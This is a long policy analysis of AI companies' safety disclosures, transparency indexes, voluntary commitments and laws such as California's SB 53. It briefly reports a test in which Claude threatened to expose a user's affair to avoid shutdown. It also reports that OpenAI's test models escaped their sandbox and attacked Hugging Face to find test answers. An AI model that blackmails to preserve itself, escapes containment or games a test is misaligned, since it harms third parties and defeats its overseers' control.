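| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Number of companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Most of the 17-point fall in the average, from 58 to 41, comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Four newcomers (xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek) received 32 or less. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell about six points, from roughly 55 to 49.

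Changes in the indicators could account for some or all of the remaining six points. The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators, and only nine carried over unchanged. The researchers also made some of the old ones stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

The researchers twice changed how they gathered information. In 2023 they relied on what the companies had already published. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and could disclose new facts in them, which explains much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's. The researchers' reports scored about half as high on average, so Anthropic's five-point drop may be a poor measure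 of its openness.

Some of the decline does not depend on how the companies were scored. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed nothing about its provider in 2025. Its GPT-4 system card described how it caught and banned people who misused the model, while the o3 card contained much less about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The evidence supports a real but modest decline, larger at OpenAI than at Anthropic or Google.

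Much of the index has little to do with the safety laws under discussion. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources, and a law like SB 53 would not make them disclose most of that. The five indicators on risks are more relevant. Anthropic and OpenAI each met three, Google and Meta each met one, and xAI met none. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results with the model, while 12 published tests of capabilities. Wan and colleagues point to two reasons for the difference. Capability scores are useful for advertising, and a report on a model's dangers may help someone sue the company.

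*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. This finding should not count as independent confirmation, because Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the report and also leads the index.

The AI Safety Index, by contrast, shows some improvement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies D+ or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+ or a C. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic again led with a C+ (2.66 points), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops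 C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The two indexes can both be right, because the AI Safety Index covers much more than disclosure, including governance, technical research and plans for controlling far more capable systems. Every company did badly on those plans in December 2025. A company can improve its grade by testing more thoroughly while publishing less about its data. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. The grades are expert judgments about an industry that the institute wants governments to regulate, so small changes between editions deserve little weight.

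### xAI and Meta

The two indexes agree more closely on coverage. xAI and Meta, which compete with the three leading companies, both disclosed less about risk in 2025 than Anthropic or OpenAI did.

xAI tied for last place in the 2025 Transparency Index with Midjourney, which makes image generators. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index's researchers wrote that the two companies shared no information about the data behind their models, the risks of the models or the steps taken to reduce them. In the AI Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between December 2025 and summer 2026 and received a failing grade. It had never signed the White House commitments of 2023, so it had not made the promise to publish reports that Google and OpenAI were accused of breaking. It had signed the Seoul commitments, but these evidently did not lead it to publish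 much.

Meta had signed both sets of commitments. It had the highest score in the first Transparency Index, but by 2025 it had fallen to last among the six companies scored in all three editions. It published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Nolan and Kahn note that critics found the safety report it did publish short and lacking in detail. For Llama 2, Meta had listed the kinds of harmful request it trained the model to handle, such as those about terrorism, self-harm or unqualified medical advice. The researchers found no similar list for Llama 4. However, Meta later rose from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index.

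The main problem with relying on voluntary commitments is coverage in xAI's case and durability in Meta's. A federal law is harder to call redundant for these two companies than for Anthropic, which published its risk test results when it released Claude 4.

IBM is the best counterexample. It scored 95 in the 2025 Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, and published facts that no frontier developer would, including what it spent on its model. No US statute required this. But IBM put the model's cost at about $10 million, which is very little by frontier standards, and it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. IBM shows that voluntary disclosure can go far beyond what a safety law would demand, though under commercial conditions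 that developers of consumer chatbots do not share.

### The senators' letters

On December 16, 2025, Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford and Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Chris Coons wrote to eight AI companies to ask for better disclosure. The senators Axios quoted on the White House pledges in 2023 all caucused with the Democrats, so interest in the subject had since spread to Republicans.

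The senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models", according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025). Their letters asked the companies for another voluntary commitment, this time to timely and consistent disclosures when they release models. The comparison fits the cards' purpose, but federal law requires nutrition labels on packaged foods in the United States, in a standard format that lets shoppers compare products.

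The senators were also worried about different harms from those a frontier safety law addresses. They wrote because of reports that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves, and they wanted the companies to study how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing. OpenAI had already published some information of this kind in an addendum to its GPT-5 system card. Two of the recipients, Luka and Character.AI, make companion chatbots and are not known for training frontier models. A law with thresholds like California's could therefore give the senators more consistent system cards from Google and OpenAI but still leave out some of the companies, and most of the harms, that prompted the letters.

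## June and July 2025: the argument over turning voluntary disclosure into federal law

In the spring of 2025, Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Congress was then debating whether states could regulate AI at all.

### Amodei's essay and the freeze on state laws

Republicans had written a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Reason explained that Senate rules restrict such bills to budgetary matters, so Senate Republicans made the freeze a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

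On June 5, Dario Amodei criticized the freeze in the New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument". According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he sympathized with the wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws but thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. He argued that a freeze without a federal plan would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

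The essay described a test in which Claude threatened to expose a user's affair unless the user dropped a plan to shut it down. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei compared such tests to trying out an aircraft in a wind tunnel. Amodei accepted the main premise of the redundancy argument, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies and gave outside researchers access to their models without a federal statute requiring it. But he wanted Congress and the White House to make disclosure compulsory because the companies' incentives to be this open might change as their models became more powerful. Developers of the most capable models would have to post their testing methods, their steps to reduce risk and their criteria for release. States could pass similar laws in the meantime, and the federal standard would later supersede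 them.

The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1, but the essay probably contributed little to that result. The Center for American Progress attributes the freeze's failure to drafting flaws and procedural problems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted Amodei alongside opponents as different as the Teamsters union and the Institute for Family Studies.

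CDT had raised concerns about incentives before Amodei did. In April, it gave two reasons why companies might go back on their transparency commitments as models improved. A more capable model may earn more, so a company loses more money if it delays a release to finish a report. The model may also have more hazardous capabilities, and the company may fear that describing them would hurt its reputation. CDT added that competition had already led some companies to disclose less.

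### Anthropic's framework of July 2025

On July 7, Anthropic published a more detailed proposal, which it said could work at the federal, state or international level. Its main provisions were these:

1. The rules would apply only to the largest developers, identified by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. As examples, Anthropic suggested annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. Someone would review the thresholds periodically.
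2. Each developer would write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it would assess and reduce unreasonable risks. These had to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harm from models acting autonomously in ways their developer did not intend.
3. The developer would publish the framework on its website, with sensitive details removed, and certify that it was following it.
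4. It would publish a system card when it deployed a model, summarizing the tests, the results and any safeguards needed, and would update the card after a substantial revision.
5. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal.
6. The standards would start out light and change as the industry and government agreed on better practices.

Most of this was existing practice, and Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had policies similar to its own. But Google would have violated the fourth provision that spring by publishing its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, unless the law exempted "experimental" models.

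The ban on lying would have added more, because a false statement about compliance would have been a violation in itself, without the proof of consumer deception that the FTC needs. Anthropic said it wanted the ban so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported false statements. Employees are often the only people who know whether a company ran the tests it described.

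The two example thresholds would cover different companies. A laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing would meet the spending threshold but not the revenue threshold. Nine days after Anthropic's announcement, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53, which until then had used only a computing power threshold.

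Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods "become outdated within months". Axios called mandating or encouraging transparency a "light-touch" approach.

### Who argues that a law would add nothing

Few people have argued outright that voluntary disclosure makes a federal transparency law redundant. Parts of the argument appear in disputes about other policies, and some of the best evidence for it comes from people who want a law.

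The closest statement is *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. After finding that its Mythos model could discover and exploit security weaknesses across the digital economy, Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave a small group of companies access so they could improve their defenses. Lyons observed that no government had needed to order this, and credited companies' "reputational and commercial incentives to self-police when the stakes are high". Lawsuits would strengthen those incentives. But Lyons was arguing against government approval of models before release, and someone could accept all of this and still favor a duty to publish.

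In *Too Much Order, Too Soon*, published by Truth on the Market, Jeffrey Depp made a related case against a "term sheet", an informal agreement on AI policy between the White House and the industry. He wrote that the industry "is already writing its own rules" and contrasted political coordination with market discipline.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed. Supporters of legislation treat this overlap as a reason to pass a law, since companies could comply with little new work.

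Organized opponents of SB 53 mostly objected to its burden. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, warned of "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship. BSA, a software trade association, worried that publishing safety protocols could create security risks. These objections are hard to reconcile with the claim that the law is redundant, because a law that imposes sweeping restrictions on a company requires something new of it. The law could still change little for Anthropic but a good deal for a competitor that publishes less.

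The strongest version of the redundancy argument would start with customers. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has argued that the market will reward safe AI. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said in an interview summarized in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared reports on a model's limits and on ways around its safeguards to carmakers' crash-test results, which reassure buyers and push other firms to improve. More than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude, and business customers have more reason than most people to ask for test results.

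Rivalry can also encourage disclosure. Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that after Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. No law required this. A company that dropped its policy now would stand out, and journalists, employees and customers would ask why.

Both Amodeis have an interest in presenting safety as good business, but their company asked for a law, so its leaders evidently do not expect the market to be enough.

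### When readers treat silence as bad news

Another argument comes from economics. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who knows a product's quality will reveal it voluntarily because buyers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

Suppose every AI company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and can publish it at no cost. Customers who know nothing about a silent company might assume its score is the average, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. The average among the silent falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only a company with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain. If the AI industry worked this way, market pressure would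 keep companies publishing, because customers would infer bad results if one stopped.

One condition for this result is that disclosure costs nothing. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, a company with a score of *x* gets *x* − 10 by publishing. If all the silent companies have scores below *x*, their average is *x*/2. The two are equal when *x* is 20, so companies below 20 now stay silent. In general, the cutoff is twice the cost. A cost of 30 points silences every company below 60, and at 50 points or more no company gains by publishing. A rise in the cost of disclosure can therefore silence companies with fairly good results as well as those with poor ones.

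Customers must also be able to trust the score, which is difficult when AI developers run most of their own tests. A statute would not automatically solve this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring those disclosures are accurate, and finds the same gap in US nutrition labeling.

Customers can learn something from a company's silence only if they know it has a result to publish. When a developer publishes nothing about biological weapons, an outsider cannot tell whether the model did badly, the developer never ran the test, or the developer withheld the result because publishing it would help an attacker. A company with an embarrassing result can therefore claim to be withholding it for safety, which the White House commitments allowed.

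Finally, customers have to understand the results and act on them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* points out that many disclosures go unread and that people often lack the background knowledge to understand them. Harvard's Ash Center adds that busy consumers may have no real choice, or no time to switch to a safer product.

If Grossman and Milgrom's result held for English hygiene ratings, almost all businesses except the worst would display their stickers, yet fewer than half of those with a 4 did. Most of the AI companies in the 2025 Transparency Index likewise published no risk tests with their models. Many customers in both markets evidently did not treat nondisclosure as a bad sign. Large corporate buyers may be more suspicious, which would help explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more.

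### What a penalty changes

The reply to the redundancy argument can be written as a comparison of what a company gains and loses by publishing its safety results. Let *B* be the gains, such as customers' trust, easier recruitment and good relations with regulators. Let *C* be the losses, including staff time, delays, bad publicity and business lost to rivals. A company that cares only about these things publishes voluntarily when *B* > *C*.

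A law adds a penalty *F* for failing to publish, which the company expects to pay with probability *p*. The company then publishes if *B* + *pF* > *C*. The law changes the company's decision only if *C* lies between *B* and *B* + *pF*. If *C* is below that range, the company would have published anyway, and if *C* is above it, the company accepts the risk of the penalty.

The following invented numbers, in millions of dollars, describe one company releasing four increasingly capable models. *B* stays at 30. The penalty is 100 and the company sees a 30% chance of having to pay it, so *pF* is 30.

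| Model | Benefit *B* | Cost *C* | Without a law | With the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 10 | Publishes (30 > 10) | Publishes (60 > 10) |
| Second | 30 | 25 | Publishes (30 > 25) | Publishes (60 > 25) |
| Third | 30 | 45 | Withholds (30 < 45) | Publishes (60 > 45) |
| Fourth | 30 | 80 | Withholds (30 < 80) | Withholds (60 < 80) |

An observer who studied only the first two models would find that the company always published and might conclude that a law would be redundant, which is true for those models but not for the third. A good record therefore shows that *B* has exceeded *C* so far, but not by how much or whether the difference is shrinking.

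The fourth model shows that a law can fail too. At the same 30% risk, the penalty would have to exceed about $167 million to change the company's decision. A maximum fine of $1 million, as in California, would not change the decision in any row of this table, even if the company were certain to pay it. But *F* includes more than the fine, because a company that breaks a law may also face lawsuits, lose government contracts and have to explain itself to its board. Whistleblower protection raises *p* by making employees more likely to report a violation.

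The example also assumes that the benefit, *B*, stays the same. If customers and governments demand more evidence as models become more dangerous, *B* will rise too. If it rose to 90, the company would voluntarily publish results for the fourth model. Amodei and CDT's prediction therefore holds only if the cost rises faster than the benefit.

### Why the cost of disclosure might rise

A company may hesitate to publish more alarming results, such as a finding that a model can help with a cyberattack, because they could frighten customers, attract regulators and give a plaintiff evidence. A penalty directly counters this reluctance, since the company already has the information and only has to release it.

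Yet publishing alarming results can be good advertising for a company that sells itself as careful, and it also implies that the company's model is powerful. Anthropic publicized the test in which Claude threatened a user, and later its findings about Mythos. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that the test with Claude was "very contrived".

Some test results are also too sensitive to publish in full. The public may be better off without details that would help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic's framework would allow companies to remove them. The public version might therefore omit the most important findings even under a law.

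A separate cause is that testing becomes harder. A model that can use software and work alone for hours can fail in many more ways than one that only answers questions. Some tests also require secret information about weapons, which OpenAI gave as a reason to prefer federal testing when it wrote to California's governor in August 2025. The extra expense comes from finding out what the model can do, and publishing the results may cost little. A law that only requires companies to publish the results they have could make matters worse, because a company could avoid an embarrassing report by running fewer tests. CDT suggested that companies would be slower to skip an important test if they had to admit it publicly, but that only works if the law makes them list the tests they did not run. If nobody knows how to measure something accurately, a penalty cannot make a company publish an accurate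 measurement of it.

Competition also raises the cost. A company that spends three weeks writing a report while its rivals release their models immediately may lose customers. Suppose that $20 million of the $45 million cost for the third model in the example is business lost to rivals that publish nothing. If a law makes those rivals publish too, the cost falls to $25 million, which is less than the benefit. The company would then publish even if it expected no penalty itself, as long as it believed its rivals would comply. A unilateral promise cannot provide that assurance, although a joint commitment might if the companies trusted one another. The effect is weaker when some rivals are abroad or below the law's thresholds.

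A general law would also reduce the advantage a company gets from advertising that it publishes more than its rivals, since they would all have to publish. On balance, competition is still the strongest reason for a statute, because it can lead every company to disclose less than it would if the others disclosed too.

Some opponents of heavy regulation accept that disclosure may decline. The venture capital firm a16z, which argues on behalf of smaller technology companies, conceded in *AI Model Facts* that without a mandate the public might understand "comparatively less about closed AI systems". By the autumn of 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* was arguing that companies had already become less transparent as their models approached dangerous capabilities. Later evidence is needed to judge whether the commitments did weaken.

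### The other positions in 2025

Reason made the sharpest criticism of Amodei's essay, warning that such regulation could keep new firms out of the market and protect the profits of established ones. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by exempting small developers. But if Anthropic already does most of what the law would require, complying would cost it little and would cost its less transparent competitors more. The charge of self-interest is therefore most plausible if the law is redundant for the company proposing it. But the charge also depends on the law changing what those competitors do, so it cannot support the claim that the law is redundant for the industry.

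Mittelsteadt, whom Reason quoted as a critic of Amodei, thought national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go". He objected to separate state laws, arguing that fifty of them would be burdensome and could even "make models less legible".

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which also favors light regulation, objected to the choice Amodei seemed to offer. State proposals included audits, liability and sometimes criminal penalties, so Chilson saw the real choice as one between a "transparency-only federal floor" and "intrusive state regimes". A floor normally lets states demand more, but Chilson's contrast makes sense only if the federal law replaces state laws. If it does, comparing it only with voluntary practice overlooks the state requirements it would replace.

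In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) feared that a weak federal law would block stronger state ones. All three work at the AI Now Institute, which studies and criticizes the power of technology companies. They agreed that the industry needed transparency requirements but called disclosure "far from enough". They cited facial recognition as a precedent. Several technology companies stopped resisting regulation in 2019, and Washington state later passed a law with Microsoft's support that prescribed optional audits, although many advocates had wanted to ban police use. Their fear had some basis, because Amodei's essay proposed that a federal standard supersede state laws. A year later, according to the Miami Herald, Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency".

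In March 2025, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). In return, participants would have received liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. They would have kept the government informed about risks, but the proposal did not require them to inform the public. Google also asked the White House to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, TechTarget reported.

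In the August letter, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to "avoid duplication" by treating a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. This was the closest any of the three companies came to arguing that voluntary commitments make a law redundant. However, Lehane was mostly describing overlap with other official schemes, and testing by a federal agency does not replace publication. When the White House later set up a voluntary testing program with unpublished results, an analyst in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* asked how the public would know that the models were safe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI was asking the state for more regulation by August 2026.

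Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, tried to turn these positions into a bill. In *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional in the autumn of 2025, Ball acknowledged that "most frontier AI developers already write such documents" and argued that a mandate would therefore be no great burden. Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would apply to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months. That averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure Anthropic gave as an example. Each company would have to publish a safety framework with criteria for halting training or deployment. Developers of language models that had at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and that minors might use would also have to publish a description of how they intended those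 models to behave.

The FTC would enforce these duties, and civil penalties would be available. For three years, states could not impose new disclosure duties on developers, or new rules on how developers handle algorithmic pricing, discrimination or mental health. After that, states would regain these powers and the federal duties would remain.

Ball's draft did not separately require companies to publish test results with each new model, which the leading companies already did. If Congress had passed it, Anthropic could have stopped issuing system cards without breaking the new law, as long as it kept publishing a framework that met the bill's requirements.

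## September 2025 to 2026: states and the European Union make disclosure a legal duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, on September 29, 2025. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to advise on what to pass instead. SB 53 follows their recommendations. Since January 1, 2026, it has required large developers to publish documents that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly been publishing voluntarily.

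### What SB 53 requires

Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, a large frontier developer must:

1. write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight;
2. publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
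3. report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
4. send the same office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
5. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith;
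6. let employees who work on these risks report dangers and violations without retaliation, and give them an anonymous way to do so within the company.

Smaller frontier developers must publish the shorter report, report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

A company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Under the 2023 White House pledges, a company could leave out dangerous findings without explanation. Readers who see a redaction at least know that something is missing and can draw some conclusion from that.

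The whistleblower protection is strong for the few people it covers. For example, once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection applies only to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who notices a false claim has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

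Those amendments weakened much of the rest of the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that no major developer published such assessments. The legislature therefore gave up a public disclosure that would have gone well beyond voluntary practice, although the state now receives summaries it did not receive before.

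### How the law would have applied to the disputes of 2025

The arguments over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 turned on terms that nobody had defined. SB 53 defines some of them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and published its model card 22 days later. SB 53's definition of deployment applies regardless of how a company labels a release. Google might have claimed the law's exemption for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but it would have been hard to describe a free public release, advertised as its most intelligent model, as mainly an evaluation. If SB 53 had been in force and the model was above the computing threshold, the delay would have been a violation. The April card would probably also have fallen short, because it left the results on dangerous capabilities for later.

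OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be "frontier." SB 53 defines that vague term by the computing power used to train a model, regardless of how the model ranks against its competitors. Usually only the company knows how much was used. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4.1, so an outsider could not tell whether the law would have required a report. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify them.

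### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, largely follow California's law. The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. These are the main differences:

| | In force | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
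|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used them | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Optional | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Independent audit every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
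| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | The accompanying code calls for outside evaluations, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but CSIS found no whistleblower protection in New York's law. Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor could test a company's claims about its own conduct, and neither California nor New York requires such outside testing.

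The EU sets its computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and its rules also cover risks such as large-scale manipulation. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, but the Act binds all five. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the rules guarantee the public little of the information that regulators receive.

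### What the fines amount to

A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer in California, takes in the state's maximum penalty of $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it took in $1 million roughly every 90 seconds. The EU's maximum for a company of that size would be about $10.5 billion, more than 10,000 times California's. The Commission can impose much less, but the EU's maximum rises with a company's revenue, while California's is fixed and so deters the largest developers least.

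California's penalty applies to each violation, but the law does not explain how to count violations. A company that publishes a report 30 days late might have committed one violation or 30. Even 30 violations would cost at most $30 million, which a company could easily earn by releasing a successful model a few weeks earlier. For companies of this size, the penalty *F* in the earlier inequality has to consist mostly of consequences other than the fine.

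Smaller frontier developers may not face even that fine, because the penalty provision, quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, names only large developers. A smaller developer that published no transparency report would break the law without being liable for a civil penalty under this section.

The risk of being caught matters too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law's general approach, also want the state to strengthen the network of people and organizations that can evaluate models.

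### Anthropic's two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

Anthropic said that much of the new framework built on practices it had followed for years, which supports the claim that the law required little new. But the framework was fuller in at least one respect, because it covers cyberattacks alongside weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy of the time had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and treated them as a subject for further investigation.

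The bigger change was that California's attorney general can sue Anthropic for a penalty if it breaks its compliance framework. If Anthropic breaks its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, it can argue that this policy is not the framework the law requires it to follow. The attorney general might answer that both documents fit the legal definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. In either case, the law prohibits Anthropic from making materially misleading claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, including claims about that policy.

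A company that keeps two documents can make modest promises in the binding one and put its ambitious promises in the other, where breaking them carries less legal risk. If every promise were binding, though, the company might make fewer of them. Anthropic argued that the law would prevent companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments, but a company can still weaken its binding framework openly.

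SB 53 does not appear to have led any major American developer to publish its first framework, because METR's December 2025 list already included the largest, even Meta and xAI. The four Seoul signatories that had published nothing similar are smaller, based abroad or both. It is less clear whether the documents have become more detailed since. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, a few weeks too early to show an effect, and nobody appears to have systematically compared frameworks or system cards from before and after the law in a published study.

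### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company placed in the "High" category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

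OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It interpreted its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and had explained its interpretation in the system card published with the model.

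Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the wording clear. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had the world's top scores on tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes.

OpenAI's reply is more convincing about autonomy than about the framework's wording. A company can reasonably rely on imperfect tests when no better ones exist. But if the framework was unclear, OpenAI could have amended it before the release instead of explaining it in another document on the same day. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects companies accused of making misleading statements. It does not apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a court would still have to decide what the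 framework required.

Before 2026, a dispute like this would have been about whether OpenAI had kept a promise. The FTC could have acted only if it could show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers. California's attorney general would need to show only that OpenAI had not followed its own framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it is not known whether the office tried to show this.

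### A break-in that the law did not cover

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July 2026. OpenAI had turned off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack, and had confined them to a network with no direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service that downloaded software for them, then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

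At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and a developer's loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. A third requires catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

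This last kind of incident excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and KQED read the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. The exclusion is narrower than that, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking, not their honesty. But exploiting a software flaw may not count as deceiving the developer at all. The legislature's late amendments also made the definition harder to meet by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

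The episode partly supports the case for voluntary disclosure. California had not ordered OpenAI to tell the public what its models had done, but it did so anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. However, Hugging Face had already announced that it had been attacked, so the incident was partly public before OpenAI explained it. When a model breaks out without harming another company, there may be no victim to report it. Neither the state nor the public can tell how often such breakouts have happened.

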